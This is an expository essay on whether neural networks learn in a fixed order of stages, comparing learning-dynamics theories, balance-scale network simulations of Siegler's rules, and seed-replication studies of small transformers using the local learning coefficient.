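The seed therefore determines which unit grows first, but the data may still determine what that unit learns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates an earlier analysis of linear attention on a problem with *d* patterns. Training could settle after learning any of the 2^*d* subsets of these patterns. With three patterns, there are eight subsets and six possible orders of learning. Yet the observed order runs from the largest pattern to the smallest. Different seeds may give the first pattern to different heads without changing this order. A related form of linear attention, which merges two sets of weights into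 one, learns all the patterns in a single drop in loss, with no intermediate stages.

The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations. When they made all the strengths equal, a linear network went straight from learning nothing to learning everything. Linear attention still showed plateaus, though shorter ones. With equal strengths, nothing in the data determines which pattern comes first, so the order presumably depends on the seed. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random starts the leading ones are closer together. Adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference.

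They also trained linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 hidden units, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. (A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative.) For the linear network, the strength that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5, as the theory predicts. This tests the theory's predictions about timing on real images, but not whether the order in which two pieces of content are learned ever changes.

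The theory also predicts when saddle-to-saddle stages should fade. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and with moderate weights the network still learns roughly from simple to complex but doesn't pause. Tanh networks are an exception even with small starting weights. They start out almost linear, so their early learning resembles that of a linear network, but the first pattern of growth doesn't lead them to a matching resting point, and their later course is unpredictable.

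Proofs cover much less than the simulations. Mathematicians have proved the full sequence from small starting weights only for diagonal linear networks, which are even simpler than the linear network above. For ordinary linear networks, the proofs either assume special starting weights or cover only the first step. Zhang and colleagues rely partly on heuristic arguments and analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that deep ReLU networks also tend to leave the first saddle in a simple direction, but that result doesn't establish the order of later stages.

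*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model whose weights start close to zero. The weights that determine where the model attends stay tiny at first, because the relevant term in the gradient vanishes at zero. Meanwhile, the other weights grow into a simple pattern. The architecture therefore sets the order of learning, provided the starting weights are small.

The second result depends on the seed. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves that when several attention patterns compete, training settles on a particular one if the starting weights favour it at least as much as every other. The theorem gives no guarantee for a seed that favours a different pattern.

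### When one feature makes another easier to learn

In the linear network, learning one component doesn't help with the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied problems in which it does. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct answer depends on only a few of them. Compare two such problems:

*f* = *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

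*g* = *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

The network has to learn which four of the *d* inputs matter. In *g*, any three of the four give no information about the output, because the fourth is equally likely to keep or reverse the product's sign. The network therefore has to find all four together. In *f*, the first term makes *z*₁ useful by itself. Once the network responds to *z*₁, only *z*₂ is missing from the second term, and each later term adds one more unknown input, which is why *f* is called a staircase function.

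Ignoring constants and logarithms, *f* takes about *d* training steps and *g* about *d*³. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 steps for *f* and a million for *g*. In general, the number of steps depends on the problem's leap, which is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are arranged to keep that number as small as possible. A problem with leap *k* should take about *d*^(*k*−1) steps when *k* is at least 2, and about *d* when *k* is 1.

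Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the sequence with a network of 300 neurons and 100 inputs. They trained it to compute the sum of four terms, which were the first relevant input and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new group of inputs.

Staircases are a better answer to Brainerd than the linear network is. The order is strict, yet it isn't a measurement sequence, because a network could compute the product of four inputs without including *z*₁ as a separate term. It would take far longer to find the product without earlier terms to build on. Changing the problem can also reverse the order. If the answer is *z*₄ + *z*₄*z*₃ + *z*₄*z*₃*z*₂ + *z*₄*z*₃*z*₂*z*₁, the last term is the same as in *f*, but the network finds the four inputs in the opposite order.

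Sometimes the theory gives only a partial order. If the answer is *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃ + *z*₃*z*₄, it contains two separate staircases. The network should learn *z*₁ before *z*₁*z*₂, and *z*₃ before *z*₃*z*₄, but the theory doesn't determine which staircase it learns first. Different seeds could interleave the two in different ways without contradicting the theory, but a rank correlation would count these differences as disagreements.

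An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), found a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn such functions in about *d* steps. The later formula for larger leaps is mostly a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using a two-layer network and a training procedure modified to train the layers separately. They showed the full sequence of plateaus only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds. They also assume that every training step uses a fresh example and that the irrelevant inputs contain no structure, which is false for text.

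### Frequent skills before rare ones

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory meant for realistic data, including text. The theory assumes that a network's abilities come in separate pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a small procedure, and that a network either has a given quantum or doesn't. It ranks quanta by how much they reduce the loss, starting with the largest reduction. An optimally trained network should acquire them in that order, so one with *n* quanta has the first *n* on the list.

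If every quantum helps equally whenever a network uses it, its usefulness depends only on how often that happens. The researchers assume that the *k*-th quantum is useful on a fraction of examples

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(α+1))

with α above zero, and that the time to learn it is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model and its data grow, even when individual abilities appear suddenly. Adding up many sudden gains, each smaller than the last, produces a smooth curve.

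The test used 500 small artificial tasks. Each input named one task and supplied 100 binary digits, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Each task used different positions, but all the tasks were equally difficult, so networks couldn't agree on the order merely because some tasks were easier than others. The tasks varied in frequency, with α set to 0.4. Performance on individual tasks improved suddenly after a plateau, and the networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent.

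Under these frequencies, the second task should take 2.6 times as long to learn as the first, but the 101st should take only 1.4 per cent longer than the 100th. A slight difference in starting weights could easily swap neighbouring tasks far down the list, so the theory predicts only a rough order. Results were noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, and Michaud and colleagues suggested that the starting weights had some influence on which tasks a network learned. The data experiments all used one seed, so they couldn't show how often a new seed reverses the order of two tasks.

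Their evidence from language models doesn't test the order either, because it concerns how often a model uses each skill rather than when the model learned it. They sorted 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill and compared the sizes of the groups. From largest to smallest, the groups shrank at about the predicted rate, though the margin of error was wide.

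The most important weakness is the assumption that the quanta are independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills might depend on one another. If they do, a rare skill can be learned before a common one that requires a prerequisite. The rule for timing is also doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. It proposes alternatives, including a "Domino" model in which some skills begin to improve when others have been fully learned.

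### Simpler solutions before more accurate ones

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches the question through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow one set of weights downhill. It gives a probability to every possible set and revises all the probabilities as examples arrive. For the weights around one solution, the theory uses an approximate score called the free energy:

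*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the solution's average loss, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. λ is smaller when many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. Because *n* grows much faster than log *n*, accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples increases.

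Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.5 and λ = 2, and a complex one has *L* = 0.4 and λ = 10. With 100 examples, the simple solution is favored because its free energy is lower, at about 59 compared with 86. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution is favored, at about 469 compared with 514. The switch happens at about 500 examples.

For a fixed set of solutions, the formula rules out a reversal, because increasing *n* can only shift the preference towards lower loss and higher λ, but it allows stages to be skipped. Suppose a third solution has λ = 6, halfway between the other two. If its loss is 0.43, it is preferred over a middle range of *n*, but at 0.46 one of the others is always preferred, and the learner goes straight from the simplest solution to the most complex. A modest change in the data could therefore remove a stage without changing the order of the others.

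Nobody has proved that ordinary training behaves this way. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) cites a proof that Bayesian inference passes through such stages, but presents the link to how trained networks develop as a hypothesis. In the formula, *n* is the number of examples, whereas a training run may go through the same examples many times. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights. A solution with lower free energy may exist elsewhere, but the network can reach it only if training provides a path, and the available paths depend on the starting weights.

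Researchers can estimate λ near a network's current weights, an estimate called the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some small transformers, they have measured stages in which the LLC falls without the loss rising, whereas the simple picture predicts that the LLC rises from stage to stage as the loss falls. After such a stage, the network's solution is simpler than the earlier one and at least as accurate, so its free energy is lower for every number of examples, and a Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start. The formula therefore can't explain why the network spent time at the earlier solution.

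Plausibly, the network couldn't reach the simpler solution directly. If so, the order of learning depends on the path of training as well as on the free energy, and singular learning theory has no proof about that path.

### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | Same order | Reversal | Skipped stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | New seeds, if starting weights are small and strengths well separated; more hidden units | Data with different strengths; large starting weights; nearly equal strengths | Equal strengths, which make components arrive together |
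| Linear attention | New seeds, if strengths are well separated; more heads, with shorter plateaus | Data with different strengths; perhaps new seeds, if strengths are equal | Merging two sets of weights, which leaves a single drop |
| Staircase functions | New seeds, for terms on the same staircase; more irrelevant inputs, with longer waits | Data that introduce the same inputs in another order | Data without a lower term, though the next term then takes longer |
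| Quantization model | New seeds and different sizes | Data that change which skills are more frequent | None, unless the data no longer call for the skill |
| Free energy | More examples from the same source | Data that change which solutions are simple or accurate | A middle solution with too high a loss for its complexity |

A smaller network may also stop early, which Piaget's criterion permits. A linear network with five hidden units learns only the five strongest components, and in the quantization model a smaller network likewise learns a shorter portion of the same list.

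All these theories allow the order to change with the task distribution, so none predicts an invariant sequence in Piaget's full sense. Ordinary reshuffling of the data matters little in any of them. The linear derivation averages over all the examples, and a Bayesian learner that has seen a fixed set of independent examples reaches the same conclusion whatever order they came in. These derivations assume that the mixture of examples stays the same throughout training, so they don't cover a curriculum, which changes the mixture.

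## Early network simulations of a Piagetian task

More than twenty years before most of this theory existed, psychologists were training networks to test whether they would go through a sequence of stages reported in children. They used the balance scale task, which Piaget devised with his colleague Bärbel Inhelder. A child sees a beam with pegs at regular distances on either side of a pivot. While blocks hold the beam still, the experimenter puts one or more identical weights on one peg on each side, then asks which side will drop when the blocks are removed, or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down. For example, if there are three weights on the second peg on the left (torque 6) and two on the fourth peg on the right (torque 8), the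 right side goes down.

### Siegler's four rules

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler reported that children's answers fit four rules, which they adopt in order. Under Rule 1, a child looks only at the number of weights. Under Rule 2, the child also looks at distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule 3, the child always considers both, but improvises or guesses when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Under Rule 4, the child compares torques.

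Siegler used six types of problem to tell the rules apart. In the last three types below, weight and distance conflict, and each type is named for the correct answer. The figures show the percentage of correct answers each rule should produce, assuming a child using Rule 3 guesses evenly among the three possible answers.

| Problem | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (both equal) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
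| Weight (only weights differ) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance (only distances differ) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

A child who moves from Rule 2 to Rule 3 gets worse at conflict-weight problems, so Rule 3 is not simply Rule 2 with something added. There is also no logical reason a learner must start with weight. The sequence as a whole is therefore not a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense, and a network could in principle depart from it.

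Researchers had tested different age groups of children once each, a weakness that Fischer complained of. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, doubted whether individual children, followed over time, would progress in as orderly a way as their networks did.

### Training problems that favour weight

James McClelland presented the first network model of the task in *Parallel distributed processing* (1989). He trained it by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how the strength of each connection in a network affects the error. McClelland built two assumptions into the model. Its hidden units, the units between input and output, formed separate channels for weight and for distance, and its training set heavily overrepresented problems with equal distances on the two sides. He reasoned that children often lift different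 numbers of objects but seldom place objects at measured distances from a pivot.

The network went through the first three rules in order and then kept switching between Rules 3 and 4. Shultz and a colleague experimented with it and found that it could reach Rule 4, but only in versions that no longer showed Rules 1 and 2.

Shultz and colleagues kept the bias in their own model, a different kind of network. They reported that in pilot runs on unbiased problems, the networks skipped Rules 1 and 2 and went directly to Rules 3 and 4.

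With one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side of a balance scale, there are 625 possible problems, and the distances are equal in 20 per cent of them. Shultz and colleagues raised this to 90 per cent in training. If the other 10 per cent are an even sample of the problems with unequal distances, a network that looks only at weight answers about 96 per cent of the training problems correctly, while one that looks only at distance gets about 26 per cent. On the full set of 625, each method gets 66 per cent. With the biased set, the network therefore gains more by learning about weight first, and so few problems require distance that ignoring them for a while adds little error.

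Nothing else in their model distinguishes weight from distance. Both enter the network as whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the correct answer depends on their product, which stays the same if the two are swapped. If 90 per cent of the training problems had equal weights instead, the networks should learn to use distance first, just as reliably. So the model can explain why children attend to weight before distance only if McClelland was right about their experience.

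### Sixteen networks

Shultz and colleagues used cascade-correlation networks, which grow during training. Each network starts with no hidden units, and training adjusts only the connections to its outputs. When the error stops falling fast enough, the training program tries out a pool of candidate units, picks the one whose activity best tracks the remaining error, freezes its incoming connections and adds it to the network. Training of the output connections then resumes. The psychologists liked this method because adding a unit resembled the qualitative change Piaget had described, with gradual adjustment between additions.

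They trained 16 networks for up to 300 epochs (passes through the training problems). They started with 100 problems and added one in each epoch of output training. Before each of those epochs, they tested the network on 24 problems, four of each type, which gave them a far more detailed record of each network than anyone had of a child.

| Rules shown | Networks | Under Piaget's criterion |
|---|---|---|
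| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | Full order |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Stopped early, which is allowed |
| 1, 2 | 1 | Stopped early, which is allowed |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Skipped Rule 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, then back to 3 and 2 | 1 | Reversed Rules 3 and 4, then regressed |

All 16 networks showed Rule 1 before Rule 2, which is fairly good evidence for that order, though with 16 runs the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 17 per cent. Two of the 15 networks that got beyond Rule 2 violated the order of Rules 3 and 4. Even the networks that followed the order often went back and forth between neighbouring rules before settling on the later one.

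The 16 runs differed in their starting connections, their randomly selected training problems and their tests, so nobody can tell which of these caused the exceptions. Shultz and colleagues had also adjusted the training in pilot runs. When they drew 100 fresh problems in every epoch, the networks hardly learned, and when they left the set of problems fixed, the networks mastered those problems before getting far through the rules. The final runs therefore show that one training environment can produce the children's order in most networks, but they are weaker evidence that networks would show it in environments nobody had selected for the purpose.

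New hidden units account for only some of the progress. The networks added 24, and 13 of these were followed by a quick move to a later rule. Seven of those moves were to Rule 3, five were to Rule 4, and only one was to Rule 2, although every network reached Rule 2. In the two networks whose connections Shultz and colleagues describe in detail, the output units simply became more sensitive to distance as the network moved from Rule 1 to Rule 2.

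*Developmental Transitions*, a later book chapter by Shultz, reports that C4.5, a program that learns by building a decision tree and has no neural network, also covered all four rules. An earlier program that learned explicit rules showed only Rule 3. The type of learner evidently affects which stages appear, but neural networks are not the only learners that show all of them.

In the same chapter, Shultz defends the skips and regressions as realistic, since psychologists who followed children over time on other tasks had seen both. He adds that a psychologist would have to test a child at very short intervals to establish that the child had skipped a stage. These are fair points about children, but if they are right, children do not meet Piaget's strict criterion either, and a model that matches children well is no longer a model of an invariant sequence.

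### How the scoring shaped the order

Shultz and colleagues decided which rule a network was using by setting limits on its scores for different groups of test problems. A network counted as using Rule 2 if it correctly answered at least 13 of the 16 balance, weight, distance and conflict-weight problems, and fewer than three of the other eight. A network that uses only weight gets 12 of the first 16 right. Getting one distance problem right brings its score to 13 and moves it up to Rule 2, although it still fails three of the four distance problems.

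The later steps were also partly built into the scoring. A network that follows Rule 2 perfectly answers 16 of the 24 problems correctly. Suppose it keeps getting those right and learns to solve the rest one at a time. It is still scored as using Rule 2 at 17 and 18 correct, then as using Rule 3 at 19 and Rule 4 at 20. Any network that improved this way would have to show the three rules in order, but it would never show the drop on conflict-weight problems that is supposed to mark Rule 3. A network can break the order only by solving several new problems between tests, or by failing some it had solved before.

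The rules also overlapped, since a network that perfectly followed Rule 2 also met the requirements for Rule 3. The researchers gave Rule 2 priority in their main analysis, then repeated the analysis with Rule 3 taking priority, and with Siegler's stricter requirement that a child using Rule 2 or 3 must solve at least three of the four distance problems. The full order was the most common result under three of the four combinations of priority and requirement. When Rule 3 took priority and Siegler's requirement applied, the most common sequence was 1, 3, 4, because few networks ever counted as using Rule 2. Skips and regressions occurred under all four combinations.

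Shultz and colleagues called the progression relatively robust because, on average, each rule appeared later than the one before it. But an average doesn't show that every network followed that order, and when a stage disappears under a reasonable change of scoring, it is hard to say whether the networks passed through it or skipped it. Shultz and colleagues noted that researchers who studied children had not acknowledged this ambiguity, so the human sequence may also depend on how responses are scored.

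Children do better when the difference between the two torques is large, though someone who compares torques should do equally well whatever its size. In one study of six- to eleven-year-olds, the share classified as using Rule 4 ranged from 5 to 37 per cent depending on this difference. The networks also made smaller errors when the difference was large.

### Gradual change that looks sudden

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) questioned whether networks of this kind have stages at all. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, they repeated McClelland's simulations and tested the network for sudden change. Their tests came from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems in which a small, steady change in conditions can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van Der Maas and Molenaar had used the theory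 to derive criteria for stages, such as spurts and test scores that cluster at two separate levels. Raijmakers and colleagues found no evidence of a stage transition in the network. A second experiment, in which the correct responses changed and the network had to adjust, suggested that it had learned links between particular inputs and responses rather than a general rule.

This result counts against the claim that the network develops in Piagetian stages, but not against a fixed order, because a network can become sensitive to weight before distance even if it does so gradually. The study concerned only McClelland's kind of network and left open whether other architectures might do better.

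One of McClelland's simulations shows how gradual change can underlie a stage. Siegler had found that when children using Rule 1 were told the answers to conflict problems, eight-year-olds often advanced, sometimes to Rule 3, but five-year-olds did not. McClelland and a colleague gave extra conflict problems to a network after 20 epochs of training, representing the younger children, and after 40, representing the older ones. Only the network with more training quickly moved to Rule 2. Its connections from the distance inputs had already grown stronger, though not enough to change its answers. Kinsbourne had doubted that teaching alone could move a child on to a later skill. In this simulation, whether the same teaching worked depended only on the amount of earlier training.

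To address the catastrophe tests, Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, added random variation to McClelland's network and let it keep learning from its own answers during testing. They compared it with data from 314 children aged six to ten, in whom other researchers had reported four of five signs of a sudden change from Rule 1 to Rule 2. In one test, the children saw a series of problems in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Twenty-six children began to use distance partway through and kept using it. Seven others went back to ignoring it, but only once the difference was smaller than when they had started using it. The network showed the same signs, even though it changed continuously.

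The signs therefore don't establish that a learner has switched from one rule to another. Schapiro and McClelland concede that a few children changed more sharply than their model does. They also had to change the original network to get this result, so it doesn't overturn what Raijmakers and colleagues found.

### Rules that children never use

Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, re-examined the cascade-correlation networks using latent class analysis. Unlike Siegler's method, which looks for rules the researcher has already named, latent class analysis sorts the patterns of answers into groups statistically, and the researcher then works out what rule, if any, each group reflects. The networks had some of the children's rules, along with others that nobody had seen before, and they did not seem able to master torque.

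The scoring allowed the 13 of 16 networks that reached Rule 4 to do so without mastering torque. A network that adds weight and distance on each side, instead of multiplying them, will correctly answer every balance, weight and distance problem and about three-quarters of the possible conflict problems. On tests constructed like those of Shultz and colleagues, it would average about 22 correct answers out of 24, and Rule 4 required only 20. This doesn't show that their networks were adding, only that the test could hardly have distinguished adding from multiplying.

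In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (2007), Shultz and Takane replied that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable groups, and that researchers should disregard the strange rules it finds in them. They also conjectured that simple extensions of the model would master torque. The critics responded in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (2007) with new simulations in which the method detected small groups reliably. Schapiro and McClelland raised a different objection, that the method assumes separate groups and its results can depend on the constraints a researcher imposes.

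The critics also argued that Siegler's scoring is itself much like a latent class analysis with very tight restrictions on the groups it can find. If so, switching back to it doesn't avoid the problem. A network that answers by a rule no child uses may still meet the requirements for Rule 3, and it will then appear to have followed the children's sequence.

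## Small networks trained many times with different seeds

The 16 balance-scale networks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the seed. Two more recent studies retrained small networks and changed only the seed. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues described the training of two transformers in detail, then compared five seeds of each. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on each of four tasks and mapped the routes they took.

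### Learning a rule from a few examples

In-context learning means using examples given in the input to predict better, without any change to the weights. Hoogland and colleagues studied it in a problem called in-context linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four random numbers *t*. The network receives another list of four numbers, *x*, and has to predict

*y* = *t*₁*x*₁ + *t*₂*x*₂ + *t*₃*x*₃ + *t*₄*x*₄ + noise

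It then receives the correct *y* and a new *x*, and so on for eight examples. If the hidden rule is (2, −1, 0, 1) and the input is (1, 1, 3, 0), the answer is 1, plus noise. The next sequence has a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help, and the network has to work out the current one from the examples so far.

The network had two layers, four attention heads in each layer and 51,717 weights. It trained for 500,000 steps, each on 256 new sequences.

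### How pauses in the LLC mark stages

Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how complex a network is near its current weights. It works roughly like a count of the weights that matter. A weight adds ½ to the LLC if the loss rises with the square of a change in that weight, ¼ if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the change has no effect. A network with three weights of the first kind therefore has an LLC of 1.5, which falls to 1 if one of them stops affecting the loss.

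The weights of a real network interact, so researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint's weights, *w*\*, a program takes many small random steps that favour low loss but stay close to *w*\*. The estimate is

LLC = *c* × (average loss over these steps − loss at *w*\*)

where *c* is a constant that the researcher's settings determine. The less the loss rises nearby, the lower the LLC. In theory the LLC exists only at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, and a network in the middle of training is seldom at one. The estimates were stable throughout training anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues describe the reason as an open question.

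They expected the LLC to pause between stages, by analogy with the free-energy argument, in which a learner stays at one solution until another becomes preferable. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a boundary wherever the slope was zero. If the LLC changes from rising to falling, its slope passes through zero. But if it rises, slows down and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so the researchers must choose a tolerance below which they count the slow period as a pause.

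The result can depend on the tolerance, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and whether the researcher measures the slope against the step or its logarithm. Once the researcher has made these four choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

The procedure divided the regression run into five stages, which Hoogland and colleagues numbered LR1 to LR5. They then looked for changes in the network that coincided with each stage.

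| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about zero, whatever the input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation step shrank to zero |
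| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking continued and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | They found no significant change |

A network that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the hidden numbers are negative as often as they are positive. Always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 4.125, with 4 from the hidden rule and 0.125 from the noise. The network's predictions were closest to zero slightly after the end of LR1.

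LR2 includes several changes that aren't marked by a stage boundary. When the network first began to benefit from the early examples in a sequence, it temporarily got worse at predicting the later ones. At around 23,000 steps it stopped gaining more from the later examples, but it kept getting better at using the early ones until training ended. It also got worse at handling inputs outside the usual range, then partly recovered. A researcher who divided training by these measures might reasonably split LR2 into two or three stages.

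The boundary between LR3 and LR4 is less well supported. The LLC falls in both stages, and the changes that begin in LR3 continue into LR4. The normalisation steps rescale the network's internal activity, using a separate weight for each internal dimension. When many of these weights reach zero, other weights that depended on them stop affecting the output, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

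LR5 is the least certain stage. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates with different random steps, the average standard deviation was 4.2, more than the LLC's entire rise during LR5. But they reused the same random steps at every checkpoint, which makes changes between checkpoints easier to see, so the rise may still be real.

The number of stages researchers find also depends on the measure they use. Two common measures of the loss's curvature around the current weights detected only one of the four boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues count this in favour of the LLC, since most of its boundaries coincide with changes they could identify in other ways. But a researcher who had relied on curvature would have reported two stages instead of five.

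### The same method on text

The second network was a small language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It had two layers of attention heads, about 3.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Based on the LLC, its training again divided into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
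|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | They found no significant change |

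For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text. The match was closest at around step 900. For LM2, they removed the model's information about position and measured how much the loss rose. The removal had almost no effect before step 900 and a growing effect afterwards. During LM2 the model also became much better at completing common sequences, such as the three tokens that make up "Linux".

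During LM3 and LM4, the model forms an induction circuit, which copies from earlier in the text. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so each position carries a record of the preceding token. A head in the second layer uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. For example, if the name "Dursley" has appeared once as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit raises the probability of "urs" when "D" comes up again. As these heads formed, having a long preceding text improved the model's predictions more, which Hoogland and colleagues use as their measure of in-context learning.

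The changes match the stage boundaries only roughly. The heads that later formed the circuit began to connect in LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output. The previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM3 and LM4. In LM5, where nobody identified a change, the loss fell almost twice as far as in LM3, so the model was certainly learning something the measurements missed.

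Even the clearest boundary in the language model, the pause at the end of LM1, may depend partly on how the researchers tokenized the text. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary may have made the pause more prominent, since a larger vocabulary makes each particular pair of tokens rarer.

They also trained a language model with only one layer. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, it matched the frequencies of token pairs most closely, started to use position and began to improve on common sequences. But its LLC had already paused at about step 400 and then fallen, so the boundary at step 900 was its second, whereas in the two-layer model it was the first. Matching the two models' stages by content shows that these early changes happened together in both, while matching them by number would suggest that the models learned different things in their second stages.

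### What the five seeds repeated

Hoogland and colleagues then compared five seeds in each setting. They say that both the starting weights and the batches of data differed from seed to seed, although their notes on training the regression models also mention a shared starting point. All five regression runs showed stages LR1 to LR5, with very similar curves. All five language models showed stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into two further stages.

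For the extra seeds they published only the curves of loss and LLC. They did not report the measurements that showed what the networks learned in each stage, such as the comparison with token pairs, the attention patterns of individual heads, or the performance on unusually large inputs. The curves therefore show only that a series of rises, pauses and falls recurred in every language model. Because the stages are numbered by position, a run that learned the same things in another order would have received the same labels if its LLC happened to rise and fall in the same way.

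For the regression networks, we can partly rule out such a run from the loss. A network that ignores the examples cannot have an expected error below 4.125, and one that uses them well has a much lower error. A run whose loss follows the same course as the main run's can therefore hardly have learned to use the examples before LR2. A language model's loss is weaker evidence, because different mixtures of skills can produce the same average. A model that had learned to copy repeated names but knew fewer common sequences might have the same loss as one with the opposite strengths.

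Runs with similar LLC curves may still differ internally. Some heads in the main regression network developed fixed attention patterns, such as always attending to the previous input. Hoogland and colleagues report that other training runs also contained heads that attend to their own position, but they do not say whether these heads formed at the same stage in every run.

With only five runs, the seed test could miss even fairly common departures. The split in LM5 shows that the method can detect a difference in the number of stages, but we can't tell whether three runs gained a stage or two runs skipped one, because nobody knows what the network learns in LM5. The LLC estimates are also noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from a possible subdivision of LM5 in their main run.

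The paper presents its results as two case studies and does not claim that the same changes happen in all transformers, since different architectures, data or training settings might change how a model develops.

### How much of the order was avoidable

Some of the ordering in these sequences follows from how the stages are defined. LR3 is marked by a decline in the network's ability to learn from examples when the inputs are large. A network can't lose an ability before acquiring it, so LR3 has to follow LR2.

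The induction circuit raises the same issue. A head presumably has to use information about position before it can pick out the previous token, and the second-layer heads depend on records from the first-layer heads. If the model copies this way, LM2, LM3 and LM4 have to begin in that order. But a network might copy repeated text in some other way, so whether the order is a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense depends on Scandura's question of how the learner does the task. It would help to disable the previous-token heads after LM4 and test whether the induction heads still find the right place.

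Other parts of the order are more informative because they could have been different. A model could memorise "Linux" before learning which tokens usually follow which in general. It could also copy a repeated name without knowing common sequences, yet the model learned many of these sequences before it formed induction heads. In the regression problem, the average loss has to pass through 4.125 as it falls, but the network could pass through that value without stopping or predicting zero. Pairs of stages like these are the best ones for testing whether the seed can change the order, but there are no measurements of content for them from the extra seeds.

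### Forty runs on one map

Hu and colleagues divided training into states based on the networks' weights, without looking at what the networks could do. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, including the average and spread of the weights, their overall size, and how strongly a typical layer can stretch the signal passing through it.

Hu and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to the statistics of all the runs on a task. Each of the model's hidden states has typical values for the 14 statistics and a probability of leading to each of the other states. The fitting program searches for the states and probabilities that make the recorded statistics most likely. They set aside a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states, using a score that penalises extra ones. Finally, they assigned every checkpoint to a state and drew a map showing only the moves between states that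 at least one run had made.

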